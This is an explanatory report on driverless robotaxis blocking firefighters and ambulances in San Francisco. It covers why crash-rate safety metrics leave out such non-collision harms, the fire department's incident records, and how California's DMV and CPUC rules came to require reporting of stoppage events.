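# Harms that safety metrics miss: robotaxis at emergency scenes and lessons for AI agents

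## How robotaxi safety is measured

A robotaxi is a taxi driven by an automated driving system (ADS), with no human driver on board. An ADS is the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task on a sustained basis. Robotaxis carry passengers in several American and Chinese cities. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, was operating in 13 areas of the United States by November 2026, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after California ban* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Companies usually argue that these cars are safe by comparing how often they crash with how often human drivers do. Since 2022, firefighters, police officers and ambulance crews have complained about robotaxis that get in their way without hitting anything.

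One complaint describes an incident on 24 January 2023, when a San Francisco crew was putting out a small sidewalk fire at Laguna and Hayes streets. Their engine was in the middle of the street with all its emergency lights on. A driverless car from Cruise, then a General Motors subsidiary, approached quickly and stopped on top of the hose, between the engine and the crew. The firefighters could not move it. One of them reached a Cruise operator over the car's intercom, and the company moved the car out of the way five minutes later. The San Francisco Fire Department recorded the incident on a form headed "Unusual Occurrence", noting no injuries and no damage to the hose reel.

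No crash rate includes those minutes, because there was no crash. The federal order that requires robotaxi companies to report certain crashes does not cover them either. The remaining record is the form itself, one of 55 that Mission Local (2023) published that August, on which someone further up the chain of command commented that the episode should be grounds to stop the program.

### What a crash rate counts

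A primary safety metric is the main number people use to judge a system's safety. For robotaxis, it is normally the number of crashes of a given severity per mile driven, compared with an estimate for human drivers covering the same distance in the same places. Waymo publishes its results this way and counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. It reports that, up to June 2026, its cars were in 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse than the human benchmark, a difference of 55 crashes. These figures imply that human drivers would have been in about 58 such crashes over the same distance, about 271 million miles in five metropolitan areas, and that Waymo's cars were in about 3.

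In the same calculation, the Hayes Street trip adds the miles the car drove to get there to the denominator and nothing to the numerator, which makes the fleet look very slightly safer. The calculation leaves out the minutes the car spent standing on the hose.

A crash rate is a good way to find out whether robotaxis injure fewer people in crashes, which is worth knowing. It does not show whether the cars are safe for everyone who needs the street.

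### Why an uncertain car stops

Engineers build an ADS for a particular set of roads, weather and other conditions, which they call its operational design domain. Sometimes the system cannot carry on. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, list nearly 30 reasons, among them a hardware fault, a lost radio link, flash ice, roadworks with special signals, an accident on the road, and events that no designer imagined. What follows goes roughly like this:

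1. The ADS registers a fault, the edge of its design domain, or a situation it cannot resolve.
2. It carries out a minimal risk maneuver, which means stopping in the least risky place it can reach. With luck that is the shoulder. Otherwise it is the traffic lane.
3. The car is now in a minimal risk condition: the stable state, usually a stop, that a driving system enters when it cannot safely continue.
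4. It stays there until a self-check or a human operator confirms that the cause has gone. If the cause does not go away, somebody has to remove the car.

SAE International, the engineering body whose vocabulary the industry uses, defines the minimal risk condition as a stopped state meant "to reduce the risk of a crash" (quoted in Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026, *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*). This definition is narrower than the name suggests, and an engineer who follows it to the letter has no particular reason to ask what the car has stopped on or who is waiting behind it.

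*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) describes an assumption behind these safety measures, that less motion means less risk. This is reasonable for a car with a failing sensor on a quiet street, but it also assumes that everyone else can adapt to a stationary car.

Stopping can itself cause a crash. In earlier simulations, several members of the Brettin et al. team found that braking in a straight line on an urban road could be unsafe with another vehicle following. Kröger and Brettin make a similar point about stopping in a motorway lane. A crash count would eventually include these collisions, but it would miss the harm a stopped car does by blocking firefighters. A fire engine on a narrow street cannot get around the car, and a ladder truck may need the exact stretch of curb where it has stopped. The car is then very unlikely to hit anything, but the delay puts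 the people waiting for the engine at risk.

Making the cars stop less would not solve the problem, because driving over a fire hose is bad too, not just stopping on one. The same department's files describe a driverless car that came to charged hoses (full of water under pressure) lying across Anza Street on 12 June 2022. It stopped completely, then accelerated to 10 or 15 miles per hour over them while a fire crew and a police officer looked on. Again there was no injury or damage. In both incidents, the car should have recognized the fire scene and taken another street.

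The Hayes Street form does not show whether the car had formally entered a minimal risk condition or was just waiting for the way ahead to clear, but the effect on the crew trying to use the hose was the same either way.

Regulators have written a lot about getting a car into this state and very little about getting it out. Kröger and Brettin reviewed European, German, Swiss and US rules and found no detailed specification for the return to traffic, and none at all for removing a car whose fault persists. They suggest that a car perhaps should not drive where its emergency stop would be unacceptable, even if it can drive there well. That could work for a motorway without a shoulder, but it does not help much with fires, which can start on any street. Their analysis also covers privately owned cars, and they note that fleets add a difficulty because the shoulder may not have room for several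 cars.

### The people on the other end of the intercom

In remote assistance, staff away from the vehicle advise it when it meets a situation it cannot resolve. They do not steer or brake it in real time, as a remote driver would. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company's agents answer specific requests from the driving software, which can use or reject the advice, and they do not continuously monitor any car. A specialist team within the group deals with emergency responders. In February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43 vehicles.

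A ratio like that is fine if cars seldom need help and do not all need it at once. Outsiders cannot check how often they need it. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how often their assistants step in, and all seven refused to disclose it (*Remote Back Seat Operators*, 2026). Several said their cars often go into a minimal risk condition when they cannot reach an assistant in time. A car that stops because it lost its connection may then need that connection to get moving again.

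Assistance on request also affects what a company knows. If the software does not classify the car's position as a problem, it sends no request, and staff may first learn that the car is blocking a fire engine when a firefighter contacts them through the intercom.

### Where a harm drops out of the record

A non-collision harm is harm or added risk that a vehicle causes without a physical impact, such as delaying an ambulance. An externality is harm that falls on people who are neither the operator nor the customer. A passenger trapped in a stalled robotaxi suffers a non-collision harm, but it is not an externality because the passenger is a customer. When a robotaxi hits a pedestrian, the harm is an externality, but it comes from a collision, so crash rates count it. The delay on Hayes Street was both a non-collision harm and an externality, and it left no wrecked Cruise car and no injury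 that anyone could claim for.

Such a harm can be missing from the record because nobody detected it. For example, an ambulance driver might see a street blocked by a robotaxi, take the next one and lose forty seconds. Probably no one would record the delay, and if the patient did badly, no one would connect that to the car. If no one had seen the car cross the hoses on Anza Street, that incident might also have gone unrecorded, since the car drove on.

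In other cases, people detect the harm but no rule requires anyone to report it. On Hayes Street, the firefighters saw what happened, and Cruise knew too because it had an operator on the intercom. But crash-reporting rules did not require a report because there was no crash.

A harm can also be officially recorded but left out of the headline number. In July 2026, the federal vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2026), wrote to developers of driverless cars that it had found a "clear pattern" of interference with first responders. It had documented cars driving into active emergency scenes and blocking ambulances and firefighters, and it refused to treat emergency scenes as rare "edge cases". The letter contains no count or rate, so it can't be used to judge how common the problem is. Even so, the regulator knew of a problem that someone who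 read only the crash comparison for the same period would have missed.

Whether a delay is undetected, unreportable, or recorded but unpublished depends on whose records are considered, since a fire department can document an event in detail that the regulator never hears about. Each case needs a different remedy. Finding undetected delays requires new observation, such as matching dispatch records with vehicle positions. Capturing unreportable delays requires changing the reporting rule. If a delay is already on file, somebody only has to publish the information next to the crash rate.

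### Safety as a set of constraints

In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University and William Widen of the University of Miami's law school trace the problem to how engineers define "safe". They begin with the industry's own standards. ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions in road vehicles, defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, and harm as physical injury or damage to persons. Under the standard, a hazard comes from behavior that departs from the design intent. By these definitions, the hose incident caused no harm, because nobody was hurt, and involved no malfunction if the designers meant the car to stop when in doubt.

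A companion standard, ISO 21448, does better by covering systems that work as built but whose specification or abilities fall short. It calls this a "functional insufficiency", the term NHTSA used in its letter. Koopman and Widen still find in it a general assumption that losses will come mainly from crashes. UL 4600, a standard specifically for autonomous vehicles, widens the idea of loss to include harm to property, animals and the environment, but it leaves the developer who writes the safety case (the structured argument that a system is safe) to define "safe".

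Koopman and Widen propose to treat safety as the satisfaction of a set of constraints. Crashing less than human drivers can be one of them. Others might be flat rules, such as pulling out of the travel lane when a fire truck has its lights and siren on, regardless of the estimated collision risk, or keeping off a street where another robotaxi is already stuck. They count "negative societal externalities" as losses, and a pattern of losses can matter more than the individual losses do separately. The strongest argument for this approach is a hypothetical in which road deaths fall by half while pedestrian deaths double. By net count this is a large improvement, but many pedestrians would disagree, and Koopman and Widen think a definition of safety has to allow for their objection.

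Constraints on robotaxis can themselves lead to deaths. Waymo estimates that its fleet prevents roughly one serious-injury crash every eight days. If that is right, keeping the cars parked until they can handle every fire scene would leave some people seriously injured who otherwise would not have been, and no one could identify them. Koopman and Widen accept that some constraints might reduce net safety. They do not offer a way to choose between stakeholders who want incompatible constraints, and they present their definitions as the start of a discussion. Much of the dispute depends on how long robotaxis delay emergency responders, on what kinds of calls, and over how many miles of driving. Without that data, Waymo's estimate can only be weighed against anecdotes about delays.

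Their evidence does not supply that figure. It consists of a close reading of the standards and a dozen kinds of real incident, taken largely from press accounts. This shows that the definitions miss some harms, but not how much harm they miss. They acknowledge that none of San Francisco's reports of interference with emergency responders had definitively led to harm to a person, and that human drivers make all of these mistakes too.

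### Sorting the stops by cause

Tandon and colleagues, engineers at two University of California campuses, classified 11 publicly documented incidents from 2022 to 2026 by which part of the driving system went wrong. Conventional driving software works in stages. Perception detects and recognizes what is around the car, planning chooses a path, and control carries it out through the steering and brakes. The researchers assigned seven incidents to control, six to planning and five to perception, with seven of the 11 assigned to two stages. For example, they classified the 2023 incident in which around ten robotaxis stalled together in San Francisco's North Beach as a control problem.

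They therefore recommend cars that interact better with people by reading police officers' gestures, following spoken instructions and making more use of remote staff. Some of this technology exists. One gesture-recognition system they review correctly recognized traffic controllers' gestures almost 97% of the time, in about 0.6 seconds. However, its developers tested it under controlled conditions with a standard set of gestures, and its performance in smoke is unknown.

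The classification is less certain than the table makes it look. Its sources are news stories, public hearings and city filings, and five of the 11 entries come from a single California Assembly hearing in April 2024. One entry concerns a food delivery robot, and another concerns a pedestrian whom a robotaxi dragged along the road, which is clearly a collision. The classification also relies on outside descriptions of what the cars did, without the vehicles' internal logs. For example, the fire department's form on the Hayes Street incident doesn't show whether the software failed to recognize the hose, which would be a perception error, or recognized it and stopped there anyway, which would be a planning error.

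Tandon and colleagues describe their collection of incidents as a small sample and say there is no fuller one because reporting is inconsistent and split among public and private bodies. The collection therefore cannot show which failure is most common. It also sorts incidents by cause, so it does not record how long fire engines waited.

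## San Francisco's fire department records, 2022–2023

The main record of robotaxi interference grew out of "Unusual Occurrence" forms like the one from Hayes Street, which San Francisco's fire officers already used to tell the chief of department about anything out of the ordinary. The first form about a robotaxi in the San Francisco Fire Department file dates from April 2022. Shortly after four in the morning, Engine 12 was on its way to a fire when it came up behind a garbage truck that had stopped in its lane. The engine couldn't go around because a driverless Cruise car coming the other way had just stopped alongside the truck. The engine had to wait until the garbage collector ran back and moved the truck.

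The officer did not say how long the delay lasted. In *Cruise Robotaxi delays SFFD fire truck*, the technology writer Brad Templeton (2022) estimated it at less than 25 seconds and thought the complaint minor compared with the deaths and injuries that robotaxis could prevent. Templeton added that a major delay that no human driver would have caused would be more serious. That is a reasonable test, and some later reports come close to meeting it.

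Only three reports in the file date from 2022. Reports became frequent in the spring of 2023, partly because the companies were putting more cars on the road and partly because superiors asked crews to file them. In late April a senior officer said that many more incidents were probably going unreported, and told battalion chiefs to make sure crews wrote them up. Any rise in the count after that reflects both more interference and more thorough reporting.

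By 7 June the department had a separate form, headed "Autonomous Vehicle Incident". It had boxes for the company, the number of cars, their license plates, whether the crew had contacted the company and how long the company took to respond. The last box could have been the most useful, but only four of the first 13 forms have a usable answer in it, and those four don't give a meaningful average response time. One of them is "1 Day", although a Waymo representative spoke to the officer through the car within minutes. The officer presumably meant the company's follow-up phone call the next afternoon.

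### Why the published counts differ

Several totals had been published by September 2023, and they do not all count the same thing. Mission Local had obtained about 15 reports by the start of May. In late June, SFist (2023), citing the *Los Angeles Times*, gave 39 incidents so far that year. On 7 August the fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, and other city officials appeared before the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi passenger services. The slides, *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues, 2023), put the year's total at about 50 written reports. But Nicholson told the meeting there had been about 55, according to Ariana Bindman's *Patient dies after robotaxis block San Francisco ambulance*, and Mission Local also gave 55 as of the next day.

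The most likely explanation is that 55 covers everything since April 2022 and 50 covers only 2023, since the file has three reports from 2022. Nicholson also said five incidents had happened in the previous week, so the slides may instead have been a few days out of date. Dara Kerr's *Why police and firefighters in San Francisco are complaining about driverless cars* assigned all 55 to the last six months, which does not fit a file that starts in 2022.

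The City and County of San Francisco's *Supplemental Comments & Updated Recommendations* (2023), filed with NHTSA on 17 August, later gave a lower number, "more than 43" reports, which involved only Cruise. By early September the department's total for both companies had passed 70, according to The New York Times' *Driverless Taxis Blocked Ambulance in Fatal Accident, San Francisco Fire Dept. Says* (2023). Two members of Congress still cited "some 50" in a letter to NHTSA on 19 September.

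City officials also published much larger totals of almost 600 incidents for both companies and 431 for Cruise. These include blocked buses, construction sites and ordinary traffic lanes, so they are not counts of delayed fire engines. Members of the public reported many of the incidents.

The number of forms differs slightly from the number of incidents because some incidents were reported twice. Two officers each reported the same Cruise car driving through a hose drill on 14 April, and a crew that used the old form for an incident on 12 June had to file it again on the new one.

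### The city's five categories

Nicholson and colleagues sorted the reports into two kinds of stop and three kinds of driving error. The file has examples of each:

- **Obstructing travel to an emergency.** On 15 June 2023 a Waymo car stopped on narrow Julian Avenue and its three occupants got out. Rescue 2, on its way to a medical call, had to back down the street and lost about four minutes.
- **Obstructing the way in or out of a station.** Waymo cars did this to Engine 2 twice in one week.
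- **Intruding into fire department operations.** During a windstorm on 21 March, two Cruise cars drove through caution tape on Clay Street, caught a fallen trolley wire on their roofs and kept going uphill until the wire pulled tight. The crew had already had the power cut.
- **Contact or a near miss with personnel or equipment.** On 13 July a Cruise car narrowly missed a firefighter who was guiding a ladder truck back into its station, and it never slowed down.
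- **Unpredictable driving near a scene.** A Cruise car that had stopped behind Engine 32 in March later pulled away, stopped in the intersection and turned into the oncoming lane before correcting itself.

In September 2022, city staff wrote about "travel lane failures", meaning cars that stopped in the road. A year later they had switched to a broader term, "street interference incidents", because many of the complaints were about moving cars.

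Cruise preferred an even narrower count, limited to stops after which its staff had to physically retrieve the car. The city objected that this might be the smallest group of consequential incidents. Cruise's count might have left out the Julian Avenue stop, where the crew took another route and nothing in the report suggests that anyone had to retrieve the car.

### Four incidents in detail

At 3:50 a.m. on 14 July 2023, Truck 5 reached an apartment building on Post Street. Fire was blowing out of a top-floor window, and the officer wrote that people lived throughout the building. A Cruise car was stopped in the middle of the lanes with its hazard lights flashing, blocking both places from which the truck could have raised its aerial ladder. The crew waited 30 seconds, then pulled over to the far side of the street and went to work without the ladder. Once the truck was out of its way, the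 car drove off by itself.

The 30-second delay is a poor measure of the Post Street incident, in which the crew lost the use of the ladder at a fire in an occupied building. The officer there did not record whether anyone needed the ladder. A table of delay times would rank this incident below one in May, when a Cruise car stood for 20 minutes behind a battalion chief's parked vehicle. The danger that officer described came afterward, when the car pulled out and narrowly missed a firefighter.

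On the morning of 5 June, Engine 2 was called to help someone who was short of breath, but a Waymo car was standing in front of the engine bay. Its passenger got out and walked away. The officer climbed in and told a Waymo employee over the audio link to move the car, which took more than two minutes. Two days later, another Waymo car stopped in the same place during another medical call. It took more than eight minutes to get that car into manual mode so that someone could move it, and Engine 2 never got to the call. The crew filed a second form, "Failure to Complete Assignment". The report includes no information about the patient or which crew went instead.

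On the afternoon of 20 April, a Cruise car entered a fire scene on Sacramento Street, stopped beside an engine and then edged forward toward the hoses and the firefighter supplying them with water. The officer in charge had that firefighter wedge blocks under a front tire. Eight to ten minutes after a call to Cruise's emergency number, the car backed out while the officer stopped traffic. Blocking the wheels does not always work. When a crew tried it on a Waymo car in June, the car drove over the block, made a U-turn and left.

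The fourth incident did include a crash. On the night of 12 June, Engine 18 was reversing along Lincoln Way with two firefighters guiding the driver and an officer holding back traffic. Human drivers stopped, but a Cruise car kept coming toward the officer, and one of the guides turned away from the engine to deal with it. Without that guide, the engine backed into an empty parked car. The crew blamed the robotaxi for the distraction, but because it hadn't touched anything, anyone classifying collisions by which vehicles hit each other would attribute this one to the fire department.

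In all four cases a firefighter had to stop doing something else. The city attributed the longer delays to the number of people involved. A firefighter could direct a human driver with a shout and a wave, but often could not talk to a Cruise car from outside. The message might then go by emergency radio to a dispatcher and on to the company's remote adviser, who might need several exchanges with the driving software before the car moved. On 26 July this took 30 minutes at a fire near 18th Avenue and Balboa Street.

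### How far the reports can be trusted

The accounts are firsthand, specific and usually written within a day or two, so they are good evidence that the incidents they describe happened. They are much weaker evidence of how often such incidents occurred, because crews filed reports only when they had the time and inclination. Police officers and parking control officers, who direct traffic around fires and constantly encountered the cars, had no reporting method, because stopping to write would have kept them from their work. The City and County of San Francisco therefore treated its own numbers as an undercount.

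Only the companies could have corrected the fire department's count. Nicholson and colleagues wrote that San Francisco did not know how many times driverless cars had stopped unexpectedly in the city, because the operators did not disclose the number. As an example, they cited Cruise's answers to NHTSA, in which the relevant numbers were blacked out. Cruise had told the city that its cars open a session with a remote adviser whenever they detect lights and sirens. If so, the company presumably had a log of these encounters and could have produced a far better count than the department's.

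The companies replied mostly with other numbers. Kerr reported that Prashanthi Rao Raman of Cruise told the August meeting that its cars had driven more than 3 million miles safely, "the vast majority of which go unnoticed". After the letter from Congress, a Waymo spokesperson said the company went beyond its reporting requirements and had hit no pedestrian or cyclist in its first million driverless miles, according to *Bay Area Lawmakers Want Cruise and Waymo To Turn Over Safety Data* (2023), from Rep. Kevin Mullin's office. That reply did not address the letter's questions about blocked lanes and interference with emergency crews.

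Waymo also pointed to its training of 2,500 first responders, including more than 900 in San Francisco's police and fire departments. City officials replied that this training did not address the current problems, and that the cars and the remote advisers needed training instead. In a joint review of sample incidents, both companies had acknowledged errors by their advisers.

By Raman's mileage figure, Cruise had 43 reports over 3 million miles, or about one for every 70,000 miles. This rate is too rough to rely on because the reports undercount the incidents and Cruise was also driving in Austin and Phoenix. Public estimates of how much the cars drove also disagree. SFCTA's *Transportation Authority holds autonomous vehicle hearing*, a notice from the county transportation agency, gives 7 million driverless miles in San Francisco in 2022 alone, about 0.2% of all driving there. That figure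 is hard to reconcile with Cruise's total unless it includes test cars with a person behind the wheel. The number of emergency scenes a car passes may also be a better denominator than miles, since a car that passes none has no chance to block one.

Even a reliable incident rate for robotaxis would need a rate for human drivers for comparison. The firefighters' reports mention many obstacles caused by people, including the garbage truck in 2022 and rows of double-parked cars on Geary Street, but the file has no matching set of forms for human drivers. Some of their offenses are recorded elsewhere, since a driver who fails to yield to a siren faces a $490 fine and a point on the license. The city complained that a gap in state law kept officers from citing a car with no driver, so a robotaxi that did the same thing might not be cited.

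Koopman and Widen observed that none of these reports had definitively led to harm to a person, and this holds for the blockages. That was partly luck, since in at least four of the spring 2023 cases the engine was heading to a call that turned out to be a false alarm or was canceled. There was also some property damage. On 9 May a Cruise car drove over hoses outside Station 2 and, by a superior's estimate, broke several thousand dollars' worth of fittings.

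### The ambulance at Seventh and Harrison

The best-known case is also one of the hardest to judge. On 14 August 2023 paramedics were treating a badly injured pedestrian, 69-year-old Sammy Davis, at Seventh and Harrison streets. Two Cruise cars had stopped in the right two lanes of the four-lane, one-way street. According to the ambulance crew's reports, the Cruise cars and an empty police car blocked the only exits, and the crew had to wait while others tried to move the Cruise cars or find an officer to move the police car. One crew member wrote, "This delay, no matter how minimal, contributed to a poor patient outcome". Davis died 20 to 30 minutes after reaching the hospital, 2.4 miles away.

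Cruise denied that its cars had impeded the ambulance and showed its video to The New York Times. In it, one car appears to leave before the crew loads the patient. The other stays in its lane while traffic, including another ambulance, passes on its right. The patient's ambulance drives past it about 90 seconds after loading. A police officer had spoken to a Cruise employee through the car, and the company moved it only after the ambulance left.

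On 12 September, the fire department and the city's transportation agency said in a joint statement, quoted in SFist's *Pedestrian Who Died in August Incident the SFFD Blamed on Cruise Vehicles* (2023), that a city bus had struck Davis. He had been crossing mid-block near the back of the stationary bus and fell as it began to move. Early coverage had said that a car hit him. The statement also called it "inaccurate" to report that the fire chief blamed Cruise for the death. Gizmodo's *A Robotaxi Was Blamed for a San Francisco Man's Death* quotes the statement as saying that the chief "has not attributed" the death to Cruise.

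A bus driven by a human caused the injuries, and at least one Cruise car was still standing in the street when the ambulance left. The length of any delay remains in dispute. If Cruise's video is complete, the ambulance waited at most 90 seconds after loading, and some of that time would have passed anyway while the crew got ready to drive. The police car may account for part of the rest. The crew member's sentence about the death is the opinion of someone who was there and knew the injuries, which included head trauma and severe bleeding. Neither the city's statement nor the press coverage cites a medical finding to support it. The city's statement did not say that there was no delay or that a delay could not have mattered.

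Public databases of AI incidents have nevertheless reached opposite conclusions about the case. According to the title of *Incident 563* in the AI Incident Database, later reports "clear Cruise of fault". The editors' note adds that, according to city officials, the delay did not contribute to the death, but the officials' quoted words do not go that far. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, lists the case in its monitor as *Cruise Robotaxis Block Ambulance, Contributing to Pedestrian Death in San Francisco* (2023) and classes the harm as a death. Neither conclusion is supported by enough evidence. Engine 2's eight minutes in June were much better documented but drew far less attention.

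### The collision with a fire truck

Shortly after 10 p.m. on 17 August, three days after Davis's death, a Cruise car and a fire truck collided at an intersection in the Tenderloin. The car, carrying one passenger, had entered on a green light. The truck was heading to an emergency and had moved into the oncoming lane to get past a red light. *GM's Cruise agrees to immediately take half its robotaxis off San Francisco's streets* (Hetzner, 2023) reports that Greg Dieterich, Cruise's general manager for San Francisco, said this had made the truck's path harder for the car to predict. A firefighter at the scene told a local television station that the car had failed to yield. An ambulance took the passenger to the hospital with injuries that Cruise believed were not severe.

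Emergency vehicles routinely use the oncoming lane, so a city robotaxi has to be able to handle the situation Dieterich described. That situation also resembles several near misses in the fire department's file. On 11 June, for example, a Cruise car had driven into an intersection that Truck 3 was crossing with its siren on, and stopped a few feet from the trailer's wheels.

The utilities commission had the fire department's 55 reports when it voted on 10 August to let Cruise and Waymo charge for rides at all hours. But the day after the collision, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed. Fortune (2023) reported that the company could run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night until the DMV finished investigating. The DMV referred to "concerning incidents" in the plural, so the earlier blockages may have influenced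 its decision, but it made the request only after a crash had put a passenger in the hospital.

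## What California required companies to report

The DMV could ask Cruise to halve its fleet because the agency had issued the permit that let the cars onto the road. Two California agencies regulate robotaxis. The DMV issues permits to test and deploy driverless vehicles and oversees how they behave in traffic. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) licenses companies to carry passengers in them, just as it licenses limousine firms. A company needs the DMV's permit first, and if the DMV suspends it, the CPUC's permission stops automatically.

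Until 2025, neither agency required a robotaxi company to describe an incident in which its car blocked a fire engine without touching it. Each now has a form with a place for that information. But the two forms use different definitions, and some of the worst stops in San Francisco's file would meet neither definition.

### What the agencies collected before 2025

Under the DMV's 2018 rules, a company testing cars had ten days to report any collision that caused injury or property damage. It also had to report its disengagements once a year, meaning times when the technology failed or someone had to switch it off for safety. If a robotaxi stopped on a fire hose but stayed in autonomous mode, the company did not have to report the stop as a disengagement.

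Both duties applied only to testing. A company needed a deployment permit to charge for rides, and once its cars were running under one, it filed neither report, only the general accident form that any California driver files after an injury or more than $1,000 of damage. So the DMV received less information about a company's cars once they entered commercial service. It learned of stalled robotaxis only from social media and the news, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing paper for a legislative hearing.

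The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) collected a lot of data, mostly about trips. Companies in its pilot program, which could not charge fares, reported totals for miles, waiting times, occupancy and wheelchair-accessible rides. Companies in its deployment program reported every trip, with its zip code and census tract, and quarterly counts of collisions, citations, assaults, harassment and payouts. They also had to count pickups and drop-offs more than 18 inches from the curb. In its *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles Deployment* (2024), the CPUC acknowledged that neither program required detailed information about non-collision incidents.

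San Francisco had tried to fill the gap with 911 calls. In January 2023 the county transportation authority asked the CPUC to reject Waymo's request to operate commercially throughout the city, citing calls about driverless cars that had stopped in traffic lanes for minutes to hours. It thought the calls covered a small part of the problem because most came late at night, when few people were around to notice, and because many people would not think to call 911 about a stopped robotaxi.

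### The permit vote of August 2023

The CPUC knew about the complaints well before it voted. On 25 May 2023, Commissioner Genevieve Shiroma issued a ruling that described robotaxis blocking traffic, light rail and first responders, along with a staff proposal to collect data on such incidents. Companies and city agencies commented in June. The commission had still not decided on the data proposal when it approved the expansion of both Cruise and Waymo on 10 August by three votes to one, with Shiroma voting against.

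In 2020, the commission set four goals for its driverless program: protect passenger safety, extend the technology's benefits to all of California's communities, improve transportation options, especially for disadvantaged and low-income communities, and reduce greenhouse gases and other air pollution. An applicant for a driverless permit had to hold the DMV's permit and submit a plan for keeping its passengers safe.

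None of the four goals covers a firefighter whose hose is under a robotaxi or a person waiting for the fire engine, because neither is a passenger. The commission considered a car's behavior toward other people on the street mainly the DMV's responsibility, so a company could meet the conditions for a CPUC permit while the fire department kept recording incidents involving its cars. This division of responsibility would have been reasonable if the DMV had been collecting information about those incidents, but its rules for commercial service did not require companies to report any.

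San Francisco challenged the California Public Utilities Commission's approval of Waymo in court, and a state appeal court ruled for the commission in 2025. The commission's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposed ruling from September 2026, notes that the approval "has withstood legal challenge". The court's ruling settled whether the commission acted lawfully, but it doesn't show how often Waymo's cars delayed fire engines.

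Waiting for the data would have meant a long delay for the companies. The commission adopted its new reporting rules on 7 November 2024, fifteen months after the vote, and the first reports under the full rules were due on 1 August 2025. Until December 2022, driverless passenger service in California had averaged under 10,000 miles per three-month period. It grew to about 672,000 miles in the summer of 2023 and to more than 2 million in the three months to May 2024.

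### How Cruise lost its permits

On 2 October 2023, less than eight weeks after the vote, a human hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car stopped, then drove on and dragged her about 20 feet. The DMV took away Cruise's permits to operate without a human driver after claims that the company had misrepresented the crash, allegedly by pausing the video before it showed the dragging. Cruise never regained those permits, and General Motors later stopped funding the robotaxi service.

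According to the Assembly's briefing paper, the DMV had only ever taken action against two companies, Cruise and Pony.ai. Pony.ai lost its driverless permit after a test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign in October 2021. The action against Cruise also followed a collision. The fire department's file on Cruise was much longer than its file on Waymo, but the blockages it recorded had led to nothing stronger than the halving of Cruise's fleet, which the company accepted voluntarily.

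Part of the explanation is that the DMV's 2018 rules allowed it only to suspend or revoke a permit. Shutting down a whole company over a few minutes' delay to a fire engine would have looked excessive, particularly with no reliable count of how often such delays happened. Suspension was much easier to justify after a crash with a badly injured victim and a disputed video.

### The CPUC's stoppage event

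The CPUC staff originally proposed collecting a report every time a car reached a minimal risk condition. Cruise, Waymo and Zoox, another robotaxi company, objected that the DMV requires cars to be able to do this and that many such stops are harmless. They wanted to report only the cars that field staff had to retrieve. San Francisco's agencies suggested that reporting every request for remote assistance could be useful, even though many requests would turn out to be trivial. The city's taxi workers also wanted reports of erratic driving, which a count of stops would not include.

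The commission settled on a category in between, the stoppage event. It has three parts:

1. A car operating under a CPUC permit has stopped.
2. It cannot proceed without outside assistance.
3. The stop lasts at least a set time, which is 30 seconds for fleet totals and two minutes for a report on the individual stop.

Outside assistance can come from a remote adviser, the company's field staff, a firefighter or anyone else. A stoppage event lasts from when the car first stops until it moves again, even if it first stopped for an ordinary reason such as a red light. Waiting at a light, yielding and letting passengers in or out do not count as stoppage events on their own. The commission's draft called the category "immobilization", but the commission adopted Waymo's suggestion of "stoppage event". The DMV later used "immobilization" for a narrower category.

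For each stop of two minutes or more, the company identifies the car and reports its exact location and when the stop began and ended. It states whether a passenger was aboard and whether the ride reached its destination. It also selects what the car was blocking from a list that includes travel lanes, bike lanes, crosswalks, intersections and transit stops. If staff had to go to the car, the company reports when they set out and when they arrived.

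One item on the list covers emergencies and combines blocking a fire station, blocking responders traveling with lights and sirens, and standing inside the perimeter of an emergency scene. San Francisco had sensibly treated these as three separate categories, since a car in front of a station can stop every call from that station, while a car inside a scene may get in the way of one hose. The required fields also leave out how long the responders waited. If a robotaxi stood in a lane for twelve minutes, the entry would be the same whether it held up an ambulance for all twelve minutes or only the last forty seconds.

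The industry argued that even this much reporting went beyond the CPUC's remit, which is passenger safety. The CPUC answered that any stopped car could have been carrying a passenger or could have left one waiting on a sidewalk. It added that the data might be useful to agencies responsible for roads and vehicles. The CPUC therefore now collects information on blocked fire engines, but its stated purpose is to protect robotaxi passengers.

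### Did the car need the help?

One of Waymo's objections concerns the second part of the definition. In a filing to the commission, Waymo (2026) repeated an argument it first made in 2024, that nobody can be certain the car needed the remote adviser's help to proceed unless an expert manually reviews each stop.

This is correct, and even a full review of the logs may not settle whether a car "cannot proceed without outside assistance," because that depends on what the car would have done if nobody had helped. Suppose a robotaxi waits behind a delivery van and sends a question to an adviser. The adviser answers after two and a half minutes, the van leaves at about the same moment, and the car drives on. The log shows the stop, the request and the answer, but not whether the car would have moved anyway.

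Waymo concluded that its totals overstate the problem, since they may include cars that were merely stuck in traffic. But if the company has to judge which stops needed help, it can also leave out stops that an outsider would have included, and the outsider has no way to check. The distinction makes no difference to a fire crew, whose engine is stuck for just as long whether the car needed advice or was about to move on its own.

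For January to March 2025, the commission used a rule without this problem. It told companies to report every stop of two minutes or more, whether or not anyone had helped, because they needed time to build systems that could identify assistance. The narrower definition applied from 1 April. A count based on duration alone is easier to verify, but it includes more harmless stops. Figures from the first quarter of 2025 are not comparable with later ones, because the change in definition alone could cause a drop.

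Companies must now report blocked lanes to the regulator, which they previously did not have to do, but much of this data may never become public. San Francisco had asked the commission to decide in advance which fields would be public, and wanted license plates and precise locations published. The commission postponed that decision until companies had made their confidentiality claims. Waymo has since claimed confidentiality for the fleet stoppage data in its quarterly reports. It voluntarily published a total for the December 2025 power outage, but stated that this did not waive its claim over anything else.

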